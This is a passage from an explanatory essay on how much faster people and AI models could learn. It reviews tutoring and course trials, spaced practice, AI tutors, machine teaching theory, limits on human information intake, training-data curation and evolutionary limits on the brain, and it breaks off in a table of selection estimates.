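*The Open Learning Initiative* (Lovett, Meyer and Thille, 2008) describes the most direct test of faster learning. In 2007, the researchers asked students at Carnegie Mellon University to take an introductory statistics course in 8 weeks instead of 15. They chose 22 of the 68 volunteers at random for the short course, and most of the others took the usual one. The short-course students worked through online lessons with frequent practice questions, hints and immediate corrections. They also met an instructor twice a week, and the software showed the instructor beforehand which topics they had found difficult.

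The two groups did about equally well in their exams. To check that the short-course students hadn't simply studied twice as hard, the researchers asked some students in both groups to record their study time for six days. Both groups spent well under three hours a week on statistics outside class. Assuming 2.5 hours a week, the short course took about 33 hours in total, including classes, and the usual course about 88, so the short-course students learned the same material about 2.6 times as fast.

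On a separate 40-question test of statistical reasoning, the short-course students improved by 18 percentage points and the others by only 3. That gap probably overstates the benefit of the short course. A national sample of students gained about 8 points from ordinary courses, and 11 of the 40 students in the comparison group did worse on the second test than on the first, so some may not have tried. Only six students from the short course and five from the usual course took part in a follow-up several months later. They averaged 72% and 67% respectively, so there was no sign that faster learning led to faster forgetting. Meyer, who helped to run the trial, reports that students who took the 2009 version again learned better in half the time.

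The advantage was much smaller in a larger trial, reported in *Interactive Learning Online at Public Universities* (Bowen, Chingos and colleagues, 2012). The trial randomly assigned 605 students at six campuses to a full term of either the same online course or ordinary teaching. According to Ithaka S+R, which ran the trial, the online students had one hour of class a week instead of the usual three to four. They scored 57% on the final exam and the others scored 55%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

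The students reached the same level with a third or a quarter of the class time, which is still a saving. But the online lessons took time too, so the total saving was smaller. The online course's instructors had a median of 5 years' teaching experience, compared with 20 for those teaching the ordinary course, and nearly all of them were new to the online course. At Carnegie Mellon, by contrast, the online course's own developers ran the trial. The 2.6-fold gain may be close to what a well-run version can achieve with good students, and less typical of results elsewhere.

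### Spaced practice and self-testing

Spreading study over time is one of the best-supported ways to improve learning, and it needs no tutor. In *Spacing Effects in Learning* (2008), Cepeda and colleagues taught 32 obscure facts to more than 1,350 people and had them review the facts after a gap of up to three and a half months. With the best gap, people later recalled 64% more facts than those who reviewed immediately, for the same amount of study. The best gap grew with the time until the test, from about a day or two for a test a week later to three to five weeks for a test a year later.

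Another way to speed up learning is to recall material from memory instead of rereading it. In *Test-Enhanced Learning*, Roediger and Karpicke (2006) had students read a short passage and then either reread it or write down everything they could remember. Five minutes later, the students who had reread the passage recalled more of it, 81% compared with 75%. But a week later, the students who had tested themselves recalled more, 56% compared with 42%.

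That reversal is a reason to be cautious about any trial that tests students straight after the lesson. In biology, a computer tutor had an effect of 0.71 and human tutors 0.66 on an immediate test, but the effects were only 0.36 and 0.39 on a later test.

If someone remembers 64% more for the same study time, they would need to study roughly 1.6 times as long by the poorer method to remember the same amount, assuming the facts are about equally hard to learn. This comparison exaggerates the gain over ordinary education, because few people learn a subject in one sitting, and school courses already return to the same topics over weeks and include some tests. Both experiments tested memory for facts and passages, and the gain may be different for skills such as writing a proof.

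### AI tutors

A language model can give each student a private tutor at very little cost, so recent trials test whether such tutors can match or beat good teaching. *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin et al., 2025) reports a trial with 194 students in a Harvard physics course. For one topic, half the students learned at home with an AI tutor while the others attended a class built around group problem-solving. The groups swapped for the next topic. The instructors had given the tutor worked solutions and told it to reveal one step at a time.

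Students learned more than twice as much with the tutor as in class, judging by the rise in their test scores. They also spent about a fifth less time on the lesson, a median of 49 minutes compared with 60 in class, so their improvement per minute was at least 2.4 times as large. The class was a demanding comparison because students solved problems in groups, which usually teaches physics better than a lecture does. But each topic lasted a single lesson and students took the test straight afterwards, so the trial doesn't show how much they remembered a month later.

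Pupils can also do well with an AI tutor without learning more. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025), Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand Turkish high-school pupils different kinds of help while they practised mathematics. Pupils with an ordinary chatbot solved 48% more of the practice problems than pupils with only their notes, but scored 17% lower than them on a later exam without the chatbot. Many chatbot users had apparently asked for answers instead of working them out.

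A second chatbot was told to give hints rather than answers, and teachers had told it which mistakes pupils commonly make. Pupils who used it solved 127% more practice problems than those without AI, but did about as well in the exam, where everyone worked alone. The hints therefore prevented the harm, but the gain during practice didn't carry over. Both chatbots used GPT-4, which is far weaker than the models of late 2026. A better model would make fewer mistakes, but it would also be better at doing the pupil's work.

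### Comparing the trials with the two factors

The table shows the trials in which the groups' times can be compared. The Carnegie Mellon hours assume 2.5 hours of study a week outside class.

| What better teaching replaced | Usual time | Time with better teaching | Ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard physics class | 60 minutes | 49 minutes | 1.2 | Higher test scores |
| Navy classroom course | 35 weeks | 16 weeks | 2.2 | Higher scores on most tests |
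| Carnegie Mellon statistics course | 88 hours | 33 hours | 2.6 | Similar exam scores |
| Shorter Navy classroom course | 19 weeks | 7 weeks | 2.7 | Higher test scores |
| Work in the Navy | 9.6 years | 16 weeks | 31 | Higher scores on most tests |
| Work on Air Force electronics | 4 years | 20 to 25 hours | 320 to 400 | Similar improvement on rare faults |

The ratios range from 1.2 to 2.7 when better teaching replaces ordinary teaching. They understate the gain wherever the faster group also learned more, but the largest ratios come from small trials, where effects tend to be overestimated. A factor of two to three seems reasonable for the best teaching now available. Only the top of that estimate reaches the bottom of the range Davidson and Houlden give for better material, which is 3 to 300.

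These trials don't support a figure of 30, let alone 300, but they don't rule out either one. Davidson and Houlden have in mind material that no human teacher could produce, including demonstrations of skill well beyond any person's. Nobody has had such material to test, so estimates of how much it could add are mostly theoretical.

The much larger ratios appear when teaching replaces work. A sailor on a ship spends most of the day on tasks that teach nothing new about computer networks. Davidson and Houlden count the gain from leaving out such tasks separately, as a factor of 3 to 10 for relevance. They reason that even a machine learning expert spends at most eight hours a day, a third of the time, on relevant study, and probably far less averaged over a life that included history and poetry.

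Counting hours alone would justify a factor higher than ten, their lower figure. Thirty years is about 263,000 hours, and eight hours a day from birth to age 30 would be about 88,000. A tenth of the 263,000 hours is about 26,000, or 13 years of full-time work, and many researchers become experts sooner than that. The chess players in Gobet and Campitelli's survey needed about 11,000 hours on average to become masters, roughly a twenty-fourth of thirty years.

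The other hours also contribute to learning. Someone who studies machine learning at 22 relies on the language, arithmetic and common sense they picked up earlier, and sleep helps to strengthen memories. The Navy's recruits could become good technicians in 16 weeks because they arrived with about 18 years of other learning. No trial has taught people one subject from birth, so the trials support a large relevance factor only for adding a specialised skill to an ordinary education. For all of a person's learning, the lower half of the 3-to-10 range is easier to defend.

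The two factors also overlap. A tutor who keeps a child's attention on the lesson both makes more of the hour relevant and improves the teaching. In Bloom's figures, attention alone accounts for a factor of about 1.4. Multiplying a relevance factor by the results of tutoring trials would count some of that gain twice.

### Can early childhood go faster?

All of these trials began with people who could already talk and recognise objects. Babies must first learn how solid things behave, what other people want and how to control their own bodies. This early learning may already be close to as fast as it can be, because evolution has had far longer to improve how infants learn than to adapt people to algebra lessons. If so, better schools would speed up only later learning, which is an objection to large estimates of how much teaching can speed up human learning overall.

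A fixed early stage would limit how much better teaching could speed up learning. If the first two years of a thirty-year education can't be shortened, even perfect teaching that reduced the other 28 to nothing would give at most a 15-fold speedup. If the first five years are fixed, the limit is sixfold. A 300-fold speedup would fit all thirty years into about five weeks, and a baby would have to learn to see, walk and talk in days.

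The objection is much weaker against Davidson and Houlden's factors, which are upward gains, meaning more skill from the same computation. A learner that spends two of its 30 years on an ordinary infancy has 28 left. If teaching in those years were 300 times as effective, they would be worth 8,400 years of ordinary learning, and the overall gain would be about 280-fold. So the early years limit how quickly a learner could reach an adult's level, but have little effect on how much it could learn in a lifetime.

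It is also uncertain how close early learning is to its limit. In *Do Babies Learn From Baby Media?* (2010), DeLoache and colleagues found that children aged 12 to 18 months who regularly watched a popular vocabulary video for four weeks learned no more of its words than children who never saw it. Children whose parents tried to teach them the same words during everyday activities, without the video, learned the most. Even at that age, some ways of teaching words work better than others.

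Vocabulary is only a small part of what a baby learns, and nobody has shown that teaching can greatly speed up the rest. Babies may learn slowly partly because their brains and bodies are still growing, and not just because they lack good material. For example, they learn to walk at around a year old partly because their legs and nerves have to develop first, and a machine would not have to wait for that.

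## How far an ideal curriculum could go

Trials of tutoring and course design compare existing methods, so they can't show how effective teaching could become. Computer scientists have studied that question mathematically by working out the fewest examples that could teach a learner a rule. The best possible lesson is hundreds of thousands of times shorter than ordinary experience for some rules, but no shorter for others.

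### Learning a cut-off point

Suppose a learner has to find a cut-off point on a line from 0 to 1, to within a small error, e. Numbers at or above the cut-off count as "yes" and numbers below it as "no". *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) compares three ways to find the cut-off.

A learner shown random numbers, each correctly labelled "yes" or "no", knows only that the cut-off lies between the highest "no" and the lowest "yes". A thousand random numbers between 0 and 1 are about 0.001 apart on average, so reaching an error of e takes about 1/e examples.

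A learner that can choose the numbers does much better. It asks about 0.5 first, and the answer shows which half of the line contains the cut-off. It then asks about the middle of that half, and so on. Each question halves the range, so the learner needs about the base-2 logarithm of 1/e questions.

A teacher who knows the cut-off needs only two examples, a "no" below it and a "yes" above it, less than e apart.

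| Error | Random examples | Well-chosen questions | Examples from a teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 7 | 2 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 10 | 2 |
| 0.000001 | 1,000,000 | 20 | 2 |

*Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) describes choosing questions, rather than learning from random examples, as an exponential speedup. In theory, this could explain the entire data gap between people and AI, since children choose what to explore and ask about, while a language model gets whatever text its developers supply. But *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* points out that children's choices look far from ideal. They may watch the same video hundreds of times, and they explore a new game largely at random. This suggests that people, too, could learn from fewer examples if they chose them better.

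Counting examples exaggerates how much the teacher saves. Locating the cut-off to within 0.001 means picking one of 1,000 intervals, which takes about 10 bits of information. Ten yes-or-no answers supply one bit each. The teacher's two examples supply the same 10 bits through their positions, which the learner has to read to three decimal places. Good teaching can leave out redundant examples, but the learner still needs as much information as the answer contains.

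### When teaching stops helping

Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, introduced a measure of how hard a rule is to teach. They start with C, the set of all rules that the learner considers possible. A teaching set for one of these rules is a set of examples, with their right answers, that fits that rule and no other rule in C. The teaching dimension of C is the size of the smallest teaching set for whichever rule needs the most examples:

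TD(C) = the maximum, over all rules c in C, of the size of the smallest teaching set for c

The lesson has to work for any learner that never contradicts the examples it has seen. This stops the teacher and learner from agreeing on a code in advance, such as showing the 37th object to mean that the 37th rule is correct.

The teaching dimension can be large even when the rules are simple. Suppose a panel has 100 switches and at most one is faulty. A teacher can show that switch 37 is faulty by testing it. But to show that none is faulty, the teacher has to test all 100, because any untested switch could be the faulty one. The teaching dimension is therefore 100, the highest possible for a set of 101 rules. If the learner knows that exactly one switch is faulty, the teaching dimension drops to 1.

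A learner who expects to be taught can avoid this problem. If a pupil assumes that every switch works unless the teacher shows otherwise, the teacher can teach "none is faulty" by saying nothing. *Optimal Collusion-Free Teaching* (2019) gives an example much like the switches and defines a teaching dimension for learners who rank the possible rules by preference. According to Zhu and colleagues, developmental psychologists have found many cases in which children respond differently when they think someone is trying to teach them.

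*From Exact Learning to Computing Boolean Functions and Back Again* (2012) shows that a teacher can't reduce the number of examples a learner needs if the learner considers every rule possible. With 20 yes-or-no features, there are about a million different cases. If any pattern of answers could be right, the answer for one case reveals nothing about the others, so the teacher has to go through all of them. An ideal curriculum therefore helps most when the learner already has good assumptions, whether from evolution or earlier learning.

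Even a teacher who knows the rule may be unable to find the shortest lesson. Goldman and Kearns prove that finding it is equivalent to the set cover problem, which is to choose the fewest sets that together include everything on a list. No known fast method always finds the best answer to this problem.

### What the teacher has to know about the learner

The best lesson for one learner can mislead another. Zhu and colleagues illustrate this with a learner that fits a straight line through the origin but pulls its estimate of the slope towards zero. Suppose the true slope is 1 and the teacher shows a point on the true line, (1, 1). With a certain strength of pull, the learner estimates a slope of 0.5. If the teacher knows this and shows the exaggerated point (1, 2) instead, the learner estimates exactly 1. But a learner with twice as strong a pull would estimate two-thirds from the same point.

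If the teacher doesn't know how cautious the learner is, no finite set of examples can teach the slope exactly. The teacher can find out by asking the learner for predictions between lessons. *Towards Black-box Iterative Machine Teaching* (2017) found that the teacher can usually still achieve an exponential saving, even counting these questions. The exception is when different states of the learner can produce the same answer and the teacher can only use rescaled versions of examples from a fixed pool. Schools are often in a similar position, because different misunderstandings can lead to the same wrong answer and teachers rely on a fixed textbook. Teachers also have to teach many pupils at once, and in general no single set of examples is ideal for all of them.

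Developers can know far more about an AI model than a teacher can know about a pupil, since they can read every parameter. In *Dataset Distillation*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2018) used that knowledge to compress 60,000 images of handwritten digits into 10 artificial ones. A network trained on only those 10 classified about 94% of new digits correctly. But the images were tailored to that network's starting parameters and worked much less well for networks that started with different ones. Designing the images also took far more computation than ordinary training would have. The experiment shows that a 6,000-fold saving in examples is possible for a simple task when the designer knows the network's starting parameters.

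### How much a person can take in

People can absorb information only so fast, however good the lesson. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) collected measurements from typing, memory contests, video games and laboratory tasks, and concluded that people process about 10 bits a second. A fast typist produces 120 words a minute, or about 10 characters a second. English text contains only about one bit per character, because most letters are easy to predict from the ones before, so the typist produces about 10 bits a second. Competitors who solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded look at it for about 5.5 seconds and memorise one of roughly 2^65 arrangements, which is 12 bits a second. A champion who memorised a shuffled pack of cards in under 13 seconds took in 18 bits a second.

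Ten bits a second is a round figure, and Zheng and Meister's table gives 28 to 45 bits a second for reading English. The ten-bit figure counts only information that affects the result of the task. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that it includes which key a person presses but not how hard they press it.

At 10 bits a second, a person who lived for 100 years without sleeping would take in about 3e10 bits, or less than 4 gigabytes. Zheng and Meister estimate that the brain's synapses could hold up to 50 terabytes, so time would limit how much a person could learn long before storage did.

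People also forget much of what they take in. In 1986 the psychologist Thomas Landauer (not Rolf Landauer, who gave the energy limit its name) estimated how much they keep. According to Merkle's *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (1988), Landauer analysed experiments in which people studied text, pictures, music or nonsense syllables and took a test minutes to days later. Many of the tests were multiple-choice, so that even a vague memory would count. To allow for guessing, he often compared the scores with those of people who had never seen the material. People retained about 2 bits per second of study, whatever the material. Over a lifetime this comes to a little over 1e9 bits, or a few hundred megabytes at most. Merkle thinks the estimate is probably accurate only to within a factor of ten.

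In *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition*, Mollica and Piantadosi (2019) give a best guess of 12.5 million bits for what an adult knows about English, with a range from 0.8 million to 41 million. Nearly all of this is word meanings. They assume about 40,000 words and idioms, each with a meaning that takes about 300 bits to tell apart from other possible meanings. The words' sound sequences take another 400,000 bits, and grammar takes only about 700.

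These estimates may miss much of what people learn without noticing. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that including unconscious signals, such as those that control walking, would make the rate much higher, though he accepted Zheng and Meister's argument for conscious tasks. Landauer's estimate also leaves out skills such as riding a bicycle.

Zheng and Meister reply that unconscious learning may involve very little information. They cite kittens whose visual cortex partly rewired itself because they grew up surrounded by vertical stripes. Learning that all the lines around them were within 20 degrees of vertical would have taken only about two bits. But that covers only one fact about what they saw. Learning to recognise thousands of objects from any angle presumably takes far more information, so the intake limit is more convincing for facts and explicit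 reasoning than for perception and movement.

### What a limited intake allows

The intake limit means that giving people more material could teach them only modestly more. Patel's 2,000 words an hour is about 2.8 bits a second, using Zheng and Meister's figure of one bit per character and five characters per word. Raising that to 10 bits a second would increase intake 3.6-fold, and reading in every waking hour would give at most 10 to 16 times as much. Better memory would help too, but a person who remembered everything they took in at 10 bits a second would keep only five times what Landauer measured.

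A larger gain would have to come from making each bit more useful. Language shows how much room there might be. Mollica and Piantadosi estimate that learning a language requires 12.5 million bits, which would take about 350 hours at 10 bits a second, or about 1,700 at Landauer's 2 bits a second. A child has about 105,000 waking hours by the age of 18. The information limit therefore allows a curriculum that teaches a language 60 to 300 times as fast, which overlaps with the upper part of Davidson and Houlden's 3- to 300-fold range for better material.

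That is only an upper bound. Reaching it would require lessons in which every bit was new, relevant and in a form that a small child could use. Children also learn many other things in those 105,000 hours, so the lessons would have to speed up more than language. The bound also depends on what the child already knows. Mollica and Piantadosi's lower estimate for vocabulary assumes that children are born with 40,000 concepts and only have to match each word to the right one. That would take about 550,000 bits, or 15 hours at 10 bits a second, compared with 330 hours to learn the meanings from nothing.

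The limit also allows large gains in subjects where general rules can replace separate facts. Someone could memorise which of the next 2,800 years are leap years, or learn that leap years are the multiples of 4, except for centuries that aren't multiples of 400. The rule takes about 80 characters, or 80 bits, and works for any year. A curriculum that taught many more such rules could make people much more capable without requiring them to remember more bits. Nobody knows how many useful rules remain undiscovered, or how many existing lessons could be shortened this much.

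No curriculum could give a person the breadth of a leading AI model. At 2 bits a second, a person would retain about 1.3e9 bits by age 30. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, found that language models can store about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, so a model with a billion parameters could store more than that. Developers can also feed a model text far faster than anyone can read, so the main question for AI is how much better the text could be.

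### Putting training data in order

Researchers have long hoped that AI models would learn faster if they saw easy examples first, just as students learn arithmetic before algebra. In *Curriculum Learning*, Bengio, Louradour and colleagues (2009) trained a network to tell triangles, ellipses and rectangles apart. It made fewer mistakes if it spent the first half of its training on simple versions, such as circles and squares. It also did better than a network that trained on the simple and ordinary shapes mixed together, so the benefit didn't come just from the extra examples.

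Later experiments were less encouraging. In *When Do Curricula Work?*, Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur (2021) tried thousands of orderings on standard sets of small photographs. Whether training started with easy, hard or randomly chosen images made almost no difference to the final result, but starting with easy images helped when training time was short or many of the labels were wrong. A possible explanation is that a network that sees every image many times eventually learns the same things in any order, while one with little time benefits from learning the common patterns first.

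Language models have followed a similar pattern. In the first BabyLM Challenge, where entrants train models on a child-sized amount of text, many entrants tried ordering the data. The organisers reported that these attempts mostly failed, though some produced modest improvements. In *Beyond Random Sampling*, Zhang, Mohamed and colleagues (2025) trained more than 200 models on up to 100 billion tokens. Models given easier text first needed 18 to 45% fewer training steps to match the performance of models trained in random order. The best measures of difficulty included how well a text compresses and how varied its vocabulary is. The benefit was largest early and midway through training, and lasted longest when the model switched to shuffled text after the easy material.

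Some earlier failures may have been due to the training method rather than the order of the text. Developers usually make smaller changes to a model's parameters as training goes on. If the best text comes last, the model changes least when it reaches the text it could learn most from. Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025) identified this problem in *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining*. They reduced the size of the changes less over training and averaged several late versions of the model. Ordering the text from worst to best then raised average test scores by 1.64% over random order in models with 1.5 billion parameters.

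These gains are small compared with how much order matters for people, who can hardly follow a calculus lesson before they know algebra. One possible reason is that a model's training text mixes every level of difficulty throughout, so the model can learn the easy parts first even when the order is random.

### Choosing and rewriting training data

Choosing which text to use has produced larger savings than changing its order. Penedo and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, had a language model grade about 450,000 web pages for educational value. They then trained a small program to predict the grades and used it to discard 92% of a large web collection. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, compared many ways of filtering text while keeping the training method fixed. The best was a simple program that selected pages resembling either answers to users' instructions or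 popular posts on a forum where people explain things in simple terms.

Other methods choose data based on what the model has already learned. *Data curation via joint example selection further accelerates multimodal learning* (Evans et al., 2024) trained models to match images with captions. It repeatedly chose batches of examples that the model still handled poorly but that a reference model, trained on carefully selected data, handled well. Such examples are likely to be learnable but not yet learned, much like the next problem a good tutor would set.

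Developers can also have one model rewrite training text for another. In *Rephrasing the Web* (2024), Maini, Seto and colleagues had a model paraphrase ordinary web pages in styles such as an encyclopedia article or a series of questions and answers, then trained a new model on both the originals and the paraphrases. DatologyAI, which sells data curation, reported larger gains from its own rewritten text in *BeyondWeb* (2025).

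| Change to the data | Compared with | Saving at the same performance |
|---|---|---|
| Easier text first (Zhang and colleagues) | Random order | 1.2 to 1.8 times fewer steps |
| Keeping educational pages (Penedo and colleagues) | Two older web collections | About 10 times less text |
| Keeping clear explanations (Li and colleagues) | Llama 3 8B, a model from Meta | 6.6 times less computation |
| Matching examples to the model (Evans and colleagues) | Earlier image-and-caption models | Up to 10 times less computation |
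| Paraphrasing web pages (Maini and colleagues) | The original pages | About 3 times faster training |
| Rewriting web pages (DatologyAI) | Ordinary web text | Up to 7.7 times faster training |

The savings can't be multiplied together, because several methods remove the same bad text. They were also measured against different starting points, some of them quite poor. DatologyAI's text, for example, gave a 7.7-fold speedup over ordinary web text but only 2.7-fold over another company's rewritten text. Penedo and colleagues measured their tenfold saving on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, which favours educational pages. A stricter filter raised academic scores further but lowered scores on tests of everyday common sense.

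Filtering also has diminishing returns. Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024) showed in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* that the best filter depends on the amount of computation available. A short training run should use only the best text, but a long one would repeat that text so often that adding somewhat worse text helps more than further repetition. The leading models have the longest runs, so they probably gain less from strict filtering than the small models in most experiments.

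The text needed to train a model in a narrow skill can be cut much further when a more capable model writes the lessons. Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Textbooks Are All You Need*, trained a model called phi-1 on about 7 billion tokens of filtered code and of textbooks and exercises that GPT-3.5 had written. It solved 51% of a set of short programming problems. StarCoder, which is 12 times as large and was trained on a trillion tokens, solved 34%. Phi-1 used about 1/140 as much text, though it trained on that text several times. But it could do little besides write short Python programs, and GPT-3.5 had itself needed an enormous amount of training text.

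Careful selection also works very well when a model already knows most of what it needs. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 59,000 difficult questions, mostly in mathematics and science, with worked solutions from a Google model. They picked 1,000 for quality, difficulty and variety, and used them to teach an existing model to reason at length. Training on these 1,000 worked about as well as training on all 59,000, and clearly better than training on 1,000 chosen at random. This fits the theory of teaching, in which a few good examples are enough once the learner has few possibilities left to choose between.

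For general training, the measured savings from better data are mostly between 3- and 10-fold, near the bottom of Davidson and Houlden's range for better material. The hundredfold savings come from narrow skills or from learners that have already had a lot of training.

### Data better than any expert can supply

All the material in these experiments came from people or from models that had learned from people. Writing for Forethought in September 2026, Davidson argued that data will become harder to improve beyond the best that human experts can supply, a level he calls the "human-quality ceiling". Two examples roughly at this ceiling are an expert's step-by-step demonstration of how to design an experiment and a training task in which a model has to reproduce complex software that experts wrote.

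Most improvements so far have brought data closer to that ceiling. Filtering removes text that is far below it, and hiring experts adds material near it. In both cases the skill already exists, in people's heads or in their work, and developers only have to extract it. Better filtering can't take data above the ceiling, because there is nothing better to select. AI systems would have to create that material themselves, which takes computation that could have gone into training. Another problem, which Davidson notes, is that a model often learns less well from text written entirely by AI than from a mixture that includes some human writing.

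He nonetheless expects data to keep improving, because setting a hard problem and checking the answer is easier than solving it. A programmer can write a test that a program must pass without being able to write the fastest program that passes it. If a model makes many attempts and trains on the best, it can learn from solutions better than any its teachers could have written. Davidson says experts already build training tasks that produce better data than humans could write this way.

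A model can also produce better demonstrations by thinking for longer. If it spends an hour on a problem it would normally answer in a minute, its answer may be good enough to train a new model to do as well in a minute. That new model can then spend an hour on harder problems. AlphaGo Zero learned Go in much this way, without any human games. It searched possible continuations to find stronger moves than its network would have picked without searching, trained the network to pick those moves, and repeated the process with the improved network.

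Go has exact rules and a definite winner, so game results could always show whether AlphaGo Zero had improved. But a model that reasons for an hour about which research project to pursue might only become more confident in a bad choice, and training on the result would then make the next model worse.

Davidson is unsure how much difference the ceiling makes. In many areas, data has been approaching expert quality for some time. If progress in those areas hasn't slowed, which he considers plausible, the effect is probably small. But progress made while approaching the ceiling may not continue beyond it, and continued progress in mathematics or programming would be weak evidence about fields where answers are hard to check.

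The cut-off example suggests why losing expert teachers might matter less than it seems. Without a teacher, the learner can reach an error of 0.001 by asking 10 questions, compared with 2 examples chosen by a teacher or 1,000 random examples. But something has to answer those questions, and the answers can be slow to get. A proof checker can respond within seconds, while finding out whether a medical treatment prevents heart disease may take years.

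## Whether evolution has found the best brain it could

A better learner would get more from the same lessons. After more than 500 million years of natural selection, the brain may be close to the best possible learner, or it may be only the best that selection happened to reach in the conditions our ancestors lived in.

### Why the brain might be near its best

Brains take a lot of energy to run, so an animal with more brain than it needs is at a disadvantage. Bostrom and Sandberg (2008), in *The Wisdom of Nature*, give the example of bats that hunt in uncluttered surroundings. These bats need a lot of energy but relatively little thought to live as they do, and their brains are small for their bodies. By the same reasoning, people would have smaller brains if the extra tissue had not been worth the energy it uses.

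Selection also favoured learning from few examples. Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, points out that people who needed thousands of examples to recognise a tiger would not have survived. A person has well under a million hours to learn everything, while AI developers who need more data can usually pay for it. So if the brain is close to any limit on learning, it is most likely the limit on sample efficiency. The pressure on training efficiency was probably weaker, since the brain uses nearly as much energy at rest as during study.

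In *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell adds that primates, whales and elephants evolved large brains separately. He puts the number of cortical neurons at about 20 billion for people, 37 billion for the long-finned pilot whale and 6 billion for elephants, all of which can live for more than 40 years. A design that separate lineages arrive at is probably a good one, but all three groups inherited their cortex from the same early mammals. Their history therefore shows that enlarging a mammal's cortex can be advantageous, not that the cortex learns in the best possible way.

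### Changed conditions

Bostrom and Sandberg devised a test for drugs and genetic changes meant to enhance people. If a change would be an improvement, they ask why people have not already evolved that way. If there is no good answer, they expect the change to have a hidden drawback. A good answer might be that conditions have changed, that people want a trait that natural selection did not favor, or that selection could not produce the better design.

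Food and childbirth are the clearest examples of changed conditions. The brain accounts for about 60% of a newborn's energy use, and a baby's head has to fit through a birth canal that walking upright keeps narrow. Among hunter-gatherers, a baby whose brain grew larger before birth, or kept growing for longer afterwards, would have been at greater risk. Plentiful food and caesarean sections have reduced those risks, so Bostrom and Sandberg think that slightly more brain growth might now be beneficial. An AI model never faced these risks. However, relaxing the limits on brain size would mostly give people more computation to learn with, and would not necessarily make them learn more from each unit of it.

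The tasks people face have changed too. Hunter-gatherers seem to have had little need to count beyond five or ten. Noticing movement at the edge of their vision helped them avoid predators, but today it makes concentrating on a textbook harder. Bostrom and Sandberg also suspect that dyslexia would be much rarer if people had depended on reading for a couple of million years.

### Different goals

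Natural selection favours whatever leads to more surviving descendants, and proving theorems seldom helped with that. Someone who spent ten hours a day on geometry would have had less time to find food or look after children.

Bostrom and Sandberg say that anyone who relies on this kind of answer should be able to explain how the improvement would have reduced the number of descendants, because otherwise it might do harm that nobody has thought of. This is easy to explain for mathematical talent but much harder for learning in general, since a person who learned everything faster would have learned faster which plants were poisonous and which neighbours were dangerous. Different goals are therefore a better explanation of why people find particular modern subjects hard than of why the brain's general method of learning would be poor.

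### Designs that selection cannot reach

A change spreads by natural selection only if it helps at once, or at least does little harm, so evolution can miss a better design if every route to it passes through worse ones. Bostrom and Sandberg illustrate this with the appendix. People would probably have been better off without one, since appendicitis was often fatal. But a smaller appendix becomes infected more easily, so each step towards losing it would have raised the risk of appendicitis.

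Davidson and Houlden give the example of a nerve in the giraffe that runs down the neck and back up again, ending close to where it began. The route was short in the giraffe's fish-like ancestors. The detour grew as necks lengthened, and no small mutation could reroute the nerve.

The brain's learning method could be stuck in the same way. Nearly everything a brain does depends on how its synapses change, so a mutation that replaced the basic rule would probably disrupt much before it improved anything. Mutations that change the size of a brain region or the length of childhood are much safer. This is a plausible reason to expect the brain's learning rule to be old and imperfect, but nobody has shown that it is.

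Evolution could not produce other designs because cells cannot build them. Bostrom and Sandberg mention titanium skeletons, diamond tooth enamel and silicon chips. This is the most important of their answers for machines, because engineers can use materials and methods that no mutation could have produced.

### Bird brains and primate brains

Birds provide some evidence that the mammalian brain is not the best evolution can do. Their ancestors separated from ours more than 300 million years ago, and their brains have a different layout. In 2016, Seweryn Olkowicz and colleagues counted neurons in 28 bird species and found that parrots and songbirds have about twice as many as primates with brains of the same weight. A raven's brain weighs about 14 grams and has about 2 billion neurons, while a chimpanzee's weighs nearly 400 grams and has about 28 billion. Yet ravens do about as well as chimpanzees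 on many tests of reasoning about objects and other animals.

Bird neurons also seem to use less energy. In 2022, Kaya von Eugen and colleagues estimated that a pigeon's neurons use about a third as much glucose as a typical mammal's. If human neurons used as little energy, the same 20 watts could run about three times as many. In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, Gwern asks why birds should have such an advantage if evolution had tuned primate brains almost perfectly.

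Birds probably evolved compact neurons partly because they fly, which makes a heavy brain a greater disadvantage for them than for monkeys. Smaller neurons may also do less work each, in which case neuron counts overstate the difference in efficiency. And the tests measure what an animal can do, not how much experience it needed. The comparison is therefore good evidence that primate brains are larger and use more energy than they have to, but weak evidence that a different brain could learn faster.

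### How much selection can change in the time available

Our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees about 6 or 7 million years ago, which is roughly 250,000 generations at 25 years each. According to Bostrom and Sandberg, a mutation that improves an animal's reproductive success by 0.1% takes about 9,200 generations to spread from one in 10,000 members of a population to half of them. Only about 27 such mutations could have spread one after another since the split, though many could have spread at the same time. A mutation with a 10% advantage would take only 92 generations, but advantages that large are rare.

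Several researchers have tried to estimate how much information selection can add to a genome. When a mutation spreads from one in 10,000 copies of a gene to all of them, selection has in effect picked one possibility out of 10,000, which is about 13 bits. For the mutation to spread this way, carriers of the older version have to leave fewer descendants, and a population can withstand only a limited amount of this in each generation. In 1961, the geneticist Motoo Kimura used this limit to estimate that selection adds about 0.29 bits per generation.

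Robert Worden argued in 1995 that evolution can add at most a few bits of design information per generation to the whole body, and a small fraction of a bit to the brain. He concluded that the human brain differs from the chimpanzee's by at most 5 kilobytes of design information, about as much as two pages of text.

The physicist David MacKay reached a very different result in a 2003 textbook. In his model, sexual reproduction shuffles many gene variants together, so selection can act on all of them at once. The number of helpful variants then varies from person to person by roughly the square root of the number of places where genomes can differ. If only the better half of each generation has children, selection can add about that many bits per generation. With 100 million such places, selection can add up to about 10,000 bits, compared with only about one bit without sex.

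| Estimate | Bits per generation | Total over 250,000 generations |
|---|---|---|
| Worden, brain only | About 0.2 | At most 5 kilobytes |
| Kimura, whole genome | 0.29 | 9 kilobytes |
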